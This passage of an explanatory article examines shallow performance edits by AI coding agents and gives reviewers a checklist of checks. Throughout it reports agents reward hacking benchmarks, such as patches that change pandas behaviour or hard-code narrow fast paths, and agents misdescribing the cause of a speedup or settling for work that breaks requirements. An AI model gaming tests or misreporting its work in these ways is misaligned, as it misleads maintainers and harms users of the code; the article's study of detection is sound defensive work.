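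In one of the five repositories, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that put duplicate tool results into a language model's prompt. Nobody approved the request, and after eight days Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got another contributor's approval within seven minutes, and merged the change seven minutes after that. Because the edit was the same both times, the different outcomes can't reflect how deep an optimisation it was.

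### Running the code again

Merge decisions can't show whether the code became faster, and neither Peng and colleagues nor Opu and colleagues ran the code. Two smaller studies did run it. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes by agents and found that 18 delivered a speedup of at least 5% and matched any figure given in the pull request description. Three fell short of their stated figure, and nine gave no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways not mentioned in the description.

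The researchers also reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. Only six achieved at least half of the stated gain, or a 1.2x speedup if the description gave no figure. The two groups were selected and tested differently, so these results don't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

Even a change of algorithm can slow code down or introduce a bug. In a merged pull request to java-util, a Java library, the agent replaced a search that checks every key in turn with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys but 9% slower on the four keys in the request's own test. It also failed to find a key if the program had inserted the keys in descending order, a bug the project fixed later. The change is still substantive in intent, because a binary search's running time grows more slowly as keys are added.

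*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether an edit worked for the reason its author gave. The study measured 82 pull requests by agents to Python projects, using workloads written by another agent that hadn't seen the descriptions. The new code was at least 5% faster in 32 cases, clearly slower in 22, and not clearly different in the other 28. It was faster in 8 of the 14 requests that cited a benchmark and in 12 of the 38 that offered only reasoning, but these numbers are too small to show that benchmarks account for the difference.

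For each pull request, the researchers looked for measurable signs that the stated mechanism was at work. For example, an edit that reads a file once instead of many times should make fewer calls to the operating system. They found such signs in 28 of the 32 faster programs. In half of those 28, the only signs came from hardware counters, mainly fewer processor instructions, which accompany most speedups whatever their cause.

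Copilot edited the photo program iPhotron and attributed the speedup to a better way of paging through the database and to loading photos only when needed. The new version took 12% less time, but it made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system, read 2.5 times as much data, and used 32% more processor time, spread over 32 threads instead of 19. The edit was probably a shallow optimisation that gained its speed by doing more work in parallel, although Copilot described a deeper one.

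## Why models make shallow edits: what the cases share and where they differ

The six bodies of evidence concern very different programs, but the shallow edits in each raise the metric without fixing the program's main inefficiency or weakness.

| Case | Metric | Typical shallow edit | What stayed the same | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolds | Share of questions right | More calls and a vote | The model's accuracy on each call | A plain vote on the same budget |
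| GSO | Speedup against the expert's | Compiler flag, wrapper or fast path | The slow compiled code | Hidden tests, reading the patch |
| SWE-fficiency | Speedup against the expert's | Cache or fast path | The cost of processing each element | The expert patch and a profile |
| Evolutionary search | Mathematical or contest score | Retuned constant | The program's structure | Tuning an earlier program, private tests |
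| Training code | Loss, or time to reach a set loss | Changed setting | The training method | An ordinary tuner, repeated runs |
| Pull requests | Approval, sometimes a timing | Cache, library swap or tidying | The program's algorithm | Running the old and new code |

Most of these checks worked by taking away something the edit depended on, such as a larger budget or a familiar input.

Researchers have measured the effect of some possible causes by changing a prompt, a reward or the feedback. They have inferred others from patterns in the results, and one is still a conjecture.

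### Rules that accept any gain

Suppose an agent can make one of two edits. A small edit passes the tests 90% of the time and gives a 1.2x speedup. A rewrite passes only 30% of the time but gives a 5x speedup. If an edit fails, the program stays at 1x. When any gain counts as a success, the small edit is the better choice because it succeeds more often. But the rewrite has the higher average speedup, at 2.2x (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) compared with 1.18x (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1) for the small edit.

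| Rule | Small edit | Rewrite | Pass rate the rewrite needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of edits with any gain | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Average speedup | 1.18 | 2.2 | 4.5% |
| Harmonic mean of speedups | 1.18 | 1.32 | 19% |

The rewrite still scores slightly higher on the harmonic mean, which SWE-fficiency uses across tasks. Even if the rewrite took no time to run, its 70% failure rate would limit its score to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

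But an agent with a good test suite can try the rewrite and fall back on the small edit if the tests fail. It then makes some gain 93% of the time, with an average speedup of 2.33, which beats either edit alone under both of the first two rules. Trying the rewrite takes only time, so an acceptance rule alone can't explain why an agent stops with half its budget unused.

The rule also fits some cases better than others. The training loops that keep any edit with a lower loss mostly produced changes to settings. But agents also submitted small edits on GSO, which gives no credit below 95% of the expert's speedup. They couldn't see the expert's speedup, so they didn't know how large a speedup they needed. The effect of acceptance rules on finished models is therefore an inference.

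### Training rewards and training data

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used different rewards to train language models to write programs for competitive programming problems. They then counted how many answers were both correct and among the fastest 30% when ranked against human solutions.

A model with 7 billion parameters reached 9.3% when it was rewarded for correctness alone, and 19.1% when it was rewarded only for programs that were both correct and fast enough for the top 30%. When every correct program was rewarded, with faster ones rewarded more, it reached between 10.4% and 12.7%. The stricter reward made the programs faster, and all of these versions solved about the same share of problems.

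Chambon and colleagues blame timing noise for the weakness of graded credit, since random differences in running time change the reward. The example above suggests that graded credit is also weak because it rewards small gains. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Even the strict reward led mostly to shallow improvements. The researchers compared a larger model trained this way with one trained only for correctness, and had another language model classify the differences between their fastest programs. In 47% of the 174 classified pairs, the speed-trained model's program was faster because of faster input and output, and in 34% because of constant-factor changes. In 13% it was faster because of a better growth rate, compared with 22% for the fastest human programs against the same baseline. The classifying model identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and the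 pairs it couldn't classify may have included subtler improvements. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward for saving a second is the same whether the program reads input faster or uses a better algorithm.

Models trained only for correctness may also seldom look for faster solutions. In a training run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers rose from 49.2% to 54.8% between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the share that were both correct and in the fastest half barely changed, going from 22.2% to 21.1%. The same may happen in much larger commercial models, but that is an inference.

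The role of training data is a conjecture. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained the CodeLlama models on about 78,000 pairs of slow and fast C++ programs. When they adjusted all the parameters of the 13-billion-parameter model, it sped up 12.8% of test programs on the first attempt. When they used a lighter method, which trains only a small set of added parameters, it sped up 0.4%. The lighter method tends to work when a model already has some skill at a task, so they suggest that examples of optimisation are rare in ordinary training data, though nobody has checked this by counting them.

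A general preference for small edits probably doesn't explain shallow ones. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much models changed beyond what a task needed. All 13 reasoning models it lists made smaller excess edits when the prompt explicitly asked for restraint, and GPT-5.5's excess fell by almost half. *CROCODIL* (2026) found that a training reward reliably shrank the edits of a small open model, while prompting didn't. How much a model rewrites evidently depends on its instructions and training, though a larger edit isn't necessarily a deeper one.

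### The risk of breaking tests

Aiming for larger speedups does reduce correctness, at least in older models. In another experiment, Shypula and colleagues gave each fast program in the training data a score from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the best known speed. They then asked the trained model for a 10. With the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the average speedup on the first attempt rose from 1.52x to 2.95x, and the share of programs that became at least 10% faster rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The share of correct programs fell from 55.4% to 38.6%. The model trained with scores would therefore suit a project that could discard failures, but not one that wanted as few broken programs as possible.

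It is unclear whether agents make shallow edits to avoid breaking tests. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which includes 18 optimisation tasks with several steps each, 94.3% of 4,068 attempted steps gave correct output. Of the steps that missed full credit, 88.2% were correct but not fast enough, so broken tests were seldom the immediate obstacle. However, we would also expect a high pass rate if agents avoided risky rewrites, so caution remains a possible cause. Testing this would require changing the penalty for a failed test and checking whether the edits got deeper.

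One GSO run looks like avoidance. The task was to speed up `np.subtract.at`, a NumPy function written in C. According to Shetty and colleagues, o4-mini read through the C files, decided not to change them and overrode the function in Python instead. The model may have been avoiding a risk or unable to write the C code.

### Missed bottlenecks and early stopping

On SWE-fficiency, a large share of the expert's gain came from files where the model saved no time. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) compared models' patches with developers' on other real projects and found that large gains generally required the model to find the same opportunity as the developer. These results show where the models fell short but don't prove that better information would have helped.

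The GSO results for GPT-5.1 come closer to an experiment. Excluding hacks, the model solved ten more tasks when a simple loop timed each patch and prompted it for another, and a further ten in PerfAgent, which also supplied a profile. The first gain suggests that the model had been stopping too soon, and the second suggests that it had been missing bottlenecks. But PerfAgent differs from the simple loop in other ways, so the profile may not explain all of the second gain.

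In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) show in detail how an agent settles for less than it could do, although they studied requirements rather than speed. In one task, a method had to repair the failed fields of a record while preserving the others. The agent considered a design that did this, then chose a simpler one that could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

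Asking an agent to criticise its own work doesn't help much, because it has already accepted its reasons for the choice. With GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated self-criticism raised the share of solved tasks from 44.3% to 46.2%. Wang and Zhang cast the agent as an adviser to the people who wrote the task and asked it where it had departed from their requirements. They then had it check each departure against the task. This raised the share to 50.2%, at less than half the cost of repeated self-criticism. The gain of six points is about three times its standard error over four runs per method, so it is probably real. If agents settle for a modest speedup in the same way, they could have improved on some of their shallow edits.

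### Visible test inputs

An agent can tailor an edit only to inputs it knows about. On SWE-fficiency, where agents see the workload that determines their score, some patches went beyond narrow shortcuts and changed what the library does. Ma and colleagues mention one that made pandas return the original table from `groupby.apply`, which is supposed to run a function on each group of rows. They also found patches that replaced `np.arange`, NumPy's function for creating a sequence of numbers, while the program was running.

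The claim that visible inputs cause such edits is an inference, because nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks with the inputs visible and with them hidden. Comparing benchmarks doesn't settle this. Agents in *SWE-Opt* couldn't see the performance tests, and most of their correct patches had no measurable effect, so hiding the tests may also have removed feedback they needed.

The form of the feedback may also matter. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) compared two ways of telling a model that its program was wrong. One gave a failing input with the expected output, and the other described the same failure as a broken general rule. The general rule led to correct programs more often on every benchmark. The experiment tested correctness, but an agent that sees one slow input could similarly tend to fix only that input.

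### Ability against effort

Some early models lacked the ability to make deeper edits. On GSO, Shetty and colleagues found that o4-mini usually failed even when given the expert's plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up a NumPy character-counting function by splitting the work among several processes, but starting them took so long that the function became slower. Yet on another task, the same model calculated exactly how much memory its arrays needed, while the human developer's code enlarged its arrays as it ran.

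On short programs, models more often lacked the idea for the improvement. Shypula and colleagues asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 to improve C++ contest programs, and it sped up 8.5% of them on the first attempt. When the prompt included four similar pairs of slow and fast programs, it sped up 51.0%. The examples came from different problems, so the model had to adapt the ideas. Once it had seen something similar, it could apparently write the faster version, as we might expect for a program that fits on one page.

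Sometimes adding one sentence to the prompt is enough to improve a model's code. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) added "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm" to the prompts for 200 problems, and every model produced fewer failed Java solutions. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) tried a similar hint on 202 problems where the choice of algorithm matters, and most of its six models wrote more efficient algorithms. These models could do better than they did by default. But such problems usually have a well-known fast solution, and a slow function in a large library may not.

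Simple prompts also have less effect on code that the model wrote itself. In *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026), a prompt with examples sped up 33.7% of human-written functions but only 19.5% of the model's own. The model may already have applied the optimisations it readily produces, or its code may have had less room for improvement.

A general lack of ability is a poor explanation for shallow edits by the strongest models of late 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the limits of efficient computation and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result "for now, the most important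 computational complexity result of the year". Proving a theorem is different from changing C code without breaking a library, and a company may spend far more computing power on a famous problem than on a pull request. Even so, if a model that can find such a proof only adds a cache, the reason isn't that it can't handle deep ideas.

A single shallow edit is therefore weak evidence about ability. Suppose a model that can't make the deep edit always makes a shallow one, and a model that can make it chooses the shallow one half the time. One shallow edit then only doubles the odds that the model lacks the ability. GPT-5.1 made two shallow patches to `np.char.replace` before writing the C routine on its third attempt. If a model kept making shallow edits after several requests, with a profile available and plenty of budget left, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

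### Who pays for a shallow edit

Extra calls to a model appear on the bill, so a buyer can decide whether the accuracy is worth the money. They become a problem only when someone reports the accuracy without the price.

The problems with a narrow shortcut don't show until the inputs change. The Datasets patch that checked only three row numbers seemed to have no drawback on the benchmark, but it could return the wrong rows for other inputs. Such errors affect users who had no part in accepting the edit and may not notice them.

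Tuning constants can produce a real and harmless gain that could have been achieved with less effort. In the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, briefly tuning an earlier program usually matched the final score. The objection then is that the search was wasteful, or that someone has called the result a discovery. Constants can also fit the public tests too closely, in which case they have the same hidden drawback as a narrow shortcut.

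Pull requests differ from the other cases because they often have to satisfy a reviewer rather than raise a score. Agents and people changed algorithms in about the same share of their pull requests, so the causes of shallow edits in this case may have little to do with language models. A person who has found a quick improvement and has other work to do is also likely to stop.

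## How to review an optimisation written by a model

A reviewer usually has a diff, a description and perhaps a claimed speedup. Checks on these range from a one-minute question to an overnight benchmark, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop when one is conclusive. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest.

### Ask what work disappears

Before running anything, a reviewer should ask the author, human or model, what work the edit removes and what should change as a result. For GPT-5's lookup table for `np.exp`, a good answer would be that an array of a million half-precision numbers now needs only 65,536 exponentials, so large arrays should get much faster and the first call on a small array should get slower. The reviewer can test both predictions. An answer such as "improves efficiency through vectorisation" is too vague to test.

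The question helps a reviewer find edits that have no mechanism, but it won't reveal that a fluent explanation is wrong, so the reviewer has to test the explanation too. For example, Copilot attributed the speedup in iPhotron to better database paging, when the new version was making more requests to the operating system.

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) describe how to test a supposed cause by changing it and as little else as possible, then measuring again to see whether the effect changes as expected. They had noticed that adding text to an environment variable that their test programs never used changed how much a compiler option helped. They suspected that the extra text shifted the stack, the area of memory that holds local variables. When they fixed the stack's position, the effect disappeared in every program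 but one. That program also copied the environment into another area of memory, so the first explanation was incomplete.

A reviewer can check an agent's explanation for a speedup by testing what it predicts. If the agent credits a cache, the speedup should vanish when the program runs on inputs that never repeat. If it doesn't, something else is responsible. The prediction has to be specific to the claimed cause. In the pull requests that Sehgal and colleagues measured, many of the signs of the claimed cause, such as fewer processor instructions, would accompany almost any speedup.

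### Look for changes that the speedup doesn't need

A diff often contains more than the optimisation. *When Models Edit Too Much* planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. One function needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and resampling that none of the tests required.

Because the researchers had planted the bugs, they knew a minimal repair for each function and could measure the excess. Call the broken code *C*, the minimal repair *G* and the model's version *M*. The distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer one. The excess is

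E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them, so its distance from the original is 0.01. A model that makes this repair and inserts 25 more tokens has a distance of 26/125, or 0.208, so its excess is about 0.2. The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points, so a reviewer can make this request without expecting fewer working repairs.

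Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. Added cognitive complexity, a second measure that counts new branches and nesting, matched their judgements only moderately.

An optimisation has no known minimal version, and a better method may rightly replace most of a function, so a large diff isn't a sign of a shallow edit. As a workaround, a reviewer could let *G* be the shortest version of the edit that keeps its speed and passes the tests. For GPT-5 mini's change to `to_dict`, *G* would be the single line that calls `tolist`, without the exception handler. The study covered only bug repairs, so this use of the measure is untested.

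### Profile the old and new versions

A profile of the old program shows what share of the running time the edited function took, and by Amdahl's law that share limits the speedup. A measured speedup above the limit must come from somewhere else, such as a change to the test. A second profile, taken after the edit, should show that the time fell in the part of the program that the author named. It also shows where the remaining time goes, though not whether that work is necessary.

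Profilers can miss work that the edit has moved, for example to other threads or into building a table while the program loads. It helps to measure whatever resources the edit is likely to use more of. Peng and colleagues list some common trade-offs: caching saves time but can use more memory, parallel code finishes sooner but can use more processor time and memory, and compression saves storage and bandwidth but takes more processor work.

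### Time several input sizes

The next check needs only a few more runs. Suppose two agents submit edits to the same slow function, and the reviewer times all three versions on inputs of three sizes:

| Input size | Original (s) | Edit A (s) | Edit B (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Growth exponent | 2 | 2 | 1.13 |

If the running time follows T = a·nᵇ for an input of size *n*, then log T = log a + b log n. The growth exponent *b* is therefore the slope of log time against log input size. Between two sizes it is

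b = log(T₂/T₁) / log(n₂/n₁)

For edit A this gives log 16 / log 4, which is 2, the same as the original. For edit B it gives log 4.8 / log 4, or about 1.13. (A line fitted through all three points has the same slope here, because each size is double the last.)

Edit A is four times as fast as the original at every size. Edit B's speedup grows from 2x to 3.6x to 6.7x. A reviewer who tried only the smallest input would choose A, but B is faster above a size of about 2,200. B's times closely fit *n* log *n*, the growth rate of ordinary sorting, so B may replace a comparison of every pair with a sort. If the trends continued to an input of 100,000, the original would take nearly three hours, A about 42 minutes and B about a minute and a half.

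The edit with the better method can still save less time if the inputs are small. If every call has 1,000 items, A saves more time. If some calls have 1,000 items and the rest have 4,000, B saves more in total once the larger calls make up more than about 13.5% of all calls. Similarly, the java-util binary search was much faster on 600 keys but slower on four.

Fixed overhead can distort the exponent. If every run of edit A included two seconds of start-up, its times would be 2.25, 3 and 6 seconds, and its exponent would appear to be 0.71, better than linear. Timing the operation alone or using much larger inputs fixes this. Noise matters less. A 10% error in the time for the largest or smallest input moves the exponent by 0.07, which is too little to confuse 2 with 1.13, but two such errors could make 1.13 look like 1.

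The exponent also doesn't reflect substantive improvements that save a constant share of the work, such as checking a number before adding up its digits in Woolf's puzzle. A wrong program can look excellent by this measure. For example, the Datasets check that read only three row numbers took the same time at every size because it skipped necessary work.

### Try inputs that the tests lack

The obvious test for a narrow shortcut is to run the program on inputs its author hasn't seen. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well this detects reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the rest.

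Fourteen programs by the three main agents passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed all the visible and hidden tests.

The hidden tests were drawn at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so they shared its gaps. One of Claude Code's heuristics tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. If 0 happens to be right for all the large inputs in a collection, hiding some of the tests won't expose the error.

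A reviewer should write inputs of kinds that the tests leave out, such as empty lists, duplicates, missing values and almost regular data. A consecutive list with two numbers swapped would nearly always have exposed the faulty Datasets check. The reviewer should also time the code on varied inputs, including some that never repeat if it uses a cache, and some that don't qualify for the fast path if it has one.

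*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applied this idea to kernels (small programs for graphics processors) written by language models. It tested them on hidden inputs from four distributions and compared them with a corrected baseline. Of the 453 kernels that passed and still appeared faster, an audit confirmed only six as reward hacks. The audit may have missed some, but this suggests that varied inputs and a fair baseline together leave few hacks.

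### Remove each edit in turn

Agents often submit several changes at once, and the total speedup doesn't show which of them matter. Ablation measures each one by taking it out. If *T* is the running time, the contribution of edit *i* is

cᵢ = T(without edit i) − T(with all edits)

A positive number means that the edit saves time. If it is close to zero, the edit is a candidate for deletion.

These numbers can mislead when edits interact. Suppose a program spends 100 seconds in one function. One edit adds a cache that avoids 90% of the calls, and another makes each call ten times as fast. Either edit alone cuts the time to 10 seconds, and both together cut it to 1 second. Removing either one then adds 9 seconds, so the formula accounts for only 18 of the 99 seconds saved. Ratios describe this case better because removing either edit makes the program ten times slower, and 10 × 10 gives the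 full 100x speedup.

Redundant edits are harder to spot. If an agent adds two caches for the same results, both look useless when tested separately, because removing one leaves the other working. Removing both would lose the whole gain. Other edits depend on each other, as when a binary search needs an earlier edit that sorts the list.

Adding each edit alone to the original program helps reveal interactions between edits. In the example, the cache saves 90 seconds when added first and 9 when added last, for an average of 49.5. The other edit has the same average, and the two averages add up to the 99 seconds saved, as they always do with two edits. Testing every combination of ten edits would take 1,024 versions of the program, so a reviewer with a long patch has to group the edits.

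The reviewer should also confirm that each version contains the intended code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a script that applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without reporting an error, and then ran the tests. An ablation run this way would measure an accidental mixture of edits.

### Give the old version the same advantages

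When an edit adds calls to a language model, the reviewer has to compare it with a baseline that spends the same amount. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, at one cent per call. An agent rewrites the program to make five calls, some of them to criticise earlier answers, and accuracy rises to 71%. For the same five cents, a majority vote over five independent calls would be right 68.3% of the time, so the rewrite looks almost three points better than voting.

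The critics' calls also include the earlier answers as input, so suppose the five calls cost seven cents in total. Seven plain calls cost the same, and their majority answer is right 71.0% of the time, so the agent's arrangement adds nothing at equal spending. Comparing it with five plain calls would have been wrong because they cost less.

Two methods that cost the same can take very different amounts of time, which matters to someone with a deadline. In mathematical experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, every method had $20, but the simple methods took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten. In a separate test on machine learning competitions, they gave every method 24 hours per contest. A simple method that shows the model a few of its earlier programs, chosen at random, beat a purpose-built system in six of ten contests.

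The old program should also get the same tuning as the new one, including the same compiler flags, library versions and number of trials of different constants. Pelleriti and colleagues used the tuning ceiling in this way to show that late rounds of evolutionary search often add little. This check misses improvements that come from a constant the reviewer didn't think to adjust. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends strongly on which constants a program exposes, so two programs with a similar structure can have very different ceilings.

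### Repeat the measurement, and change the set-up

Fresh runs come last because small gains can need many of them. If running times vary with a standard deviation *σ* and the reviewer wants to detect a difference *δ*, each version needs roughly

n = 16(σ/δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test. When times vary by 2%, detecting a 2% gain takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 1% gain takes about 64. The runs should be new ones, because a search picks winners partly by luck. It also helps to alternate between the old and new versions, so that if the processor slows down as it heats up, both are affected.

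Hoefler and Belli (2015) sampled 120 papers from three leading conferences for *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* and found that it was often unclear whether a reported improvement was more than noise. Repeating the measurements fixes that problem but doesn't remove a bias that affects every run in the same way.

Mytkowicz and colleagues showed how large such a bias can be. They compared two optimisation settings of the gcc compiler, -O2 and the more aggressive -O3, on 12 standard C programs. For one program, changing only the order in which the build joined the compiled files changed the result from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. For another, adding to the unused environment variable changed it from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. They ran each version five times per set-up and got consistent results, so someone using a single set-up would have had no reason to doubt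 the answer.

Averaging over all 12 programs didn't solve the problem, since the average speedup still varied by 7% between set-ups. Deliberately varying the set-up worked better. Measuring the first program in all 484 combinations of 22 file orders and 22 environment sizes gave an estimated speedup of 1.007x, plus or minus 0.003. The processors are now old, and the size of the effect may differ on current ones. On the standard programs, the bias was large enough to account for a 5% speedup measured in a single set-up. Very short programs can be far more sensitive. In a test loop of a few lines, the unused environment variable often changed the running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%, so even a 2x speedup on a tiny benchmark could be due to memory layout alone.

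The choice of workload can also bias the results. Mytkowicz and colleagues cite a well-known suite of Java benchmarks that used memory less intensively than typical Java programs, and so would understate the benefit of an improvement in memory management. Where possible, a project should time edits on a sample of inputs from real use, in their real proportions.

Averages can also be a poor guide to what a user will experience. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of one scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but scores lower than the first in 90% of runs. They recommend also reporting the probability that a single run of one method beats a single run of the other.

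### Using a model as the judge

Reading every patch this closely takes time, so projects can give some of the work to a language model, as GSO does with its HackDetector. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor and colleagues showed several models each problem and the agent's final program, and asked them to classify the program as a reward hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

GPT-5 reviewed 290 programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for problems with clear tests. It wrongly flagged one program as a hack and missed no known hacks. Held-out tests added little. Whenever a program failed only those tests and GPT-5 classified it as legitimate, the classification was correct.

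The low rate of false alarms is well supported, but the absence of misses is not, because the paper's breakdown shows only four hacks among those 290 programs. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in 16. People also checked only a few of the unflagged programs, so they may have missed some hacks.

One of GPT-5's mistakes was to classify a program as a heuristic when it was not. The program contained a constant that a comment described as tuned for performance, but any value above a certain threshold gave correct answers, and the constant affected only the speed. Gabor and colleagues warn that precomputing common or difficult cases, a normal optimisation, can also be mistaken for hard-coding the answers.

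Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for the input 1 it accepted only 20250126 and 1. GPT-5, the judge, made four errors on 18 programs for such problems. Two of these were misses, both involving tests with wrong expected answers. GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so a program written to match a wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake. A judge of optimisations should therefore see the tests, the timed workload and a statement of what real users do.

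Larger tasks are harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's study of reward hacking by GPT-5 on more complex tasks. METR's detection method wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. About 2.3% of the runs were hacks. In 1,000 such runs, we would expect the method to catch about 19 of 23 hacks and wrongly flag about 45 honest runs. About seven in ten flags would be wrong, so a flag should lead to human review rather than automatic rejection.

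Adding a second model as a judge helps less than one might expect from how often the two judges agree. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a set of deliberately difficult cases. On 23 where the two models agreed, their verdict matched the human one only 18 times. The models agreed least on tasks where they had to decide whether a gain was more than noise, because they used different thresholds. A project can avoid that disagreement by setting the threshold itself.

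Judges may also be too lenient about shallow work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models tended to excuse degenerate implementations as poor engineering rather than call them reward hacking, even with a more explicit prompt. The models quoted specific lines of code in most of their correct verdicts, so it seems sensible to ask a judge for the suspect line and an input on which the edit should fail or lose its speedup, and then to run that input.

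Running the code matters because a judge can be confident but wrong. In one configuration tested in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a judge decided that new tests had closed the loopholes in seven of eight tasks. Running the code confirmed this for only one task, although many of the checks were inconclusive.

Some edits will remain doubtful after review. *KernelBench-Verified* let its judges answer "uncertain" when the code alone couldn't settle whether a kernel was correct, and human reviewers should have the same option. An edit should wait if its correctness is in doubt. If the only doubt is whether it improves the algorithm, the project can merge it for the measured gain without claiming a new method.

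### Checklist

| Check | Question | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What work disappears, and what should change as a result? | Tested on pull requests, but the signs were often unspecific |
| Diff | Which lines could go without losing the gain? | Tested on small bug repairs only |
| Profile | Did the time fall where the author said it would? | Helped an agent write better patches; use in review rests on reasoning |
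| Input size | Does the speedup grow, stay level or shrink? | Rests on the mathematics of growth rates |
| New inputs | Is it right and fast on inputs the tests lack? | Tested; hidden tests catch some hacks and miss others |
| Ablation | What does each edit contribute? | Rests on reasoning |
| Budget | Does it beat the old method at equal cost? | Tested on scaffolds and code search |
| Tuning | Does it beat the old program after equal tuning? | Tested on evolved programs and training scripts |
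| Fresh runs | Does the gain survive new runs and a changed set-up? | Tested; some gains disappeared or reversed |

A project should accept a shallow edit if it is correct on every input the old code handled, its gain holds on real workloads, and the gain is worth any extra spending, memory or maintenance. The edit's description should say that the method is unchanged and list the drawbacks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's edit to Matplotlib, it could read: "This shallow optimisation stores the last rotation matrix and reuses it when the angle repeats. It is 2.4x faster on the benchmark, which repeats the angle, but slightly slower when every angle is new. It keeps one extra 3 by 3 matrix per object."
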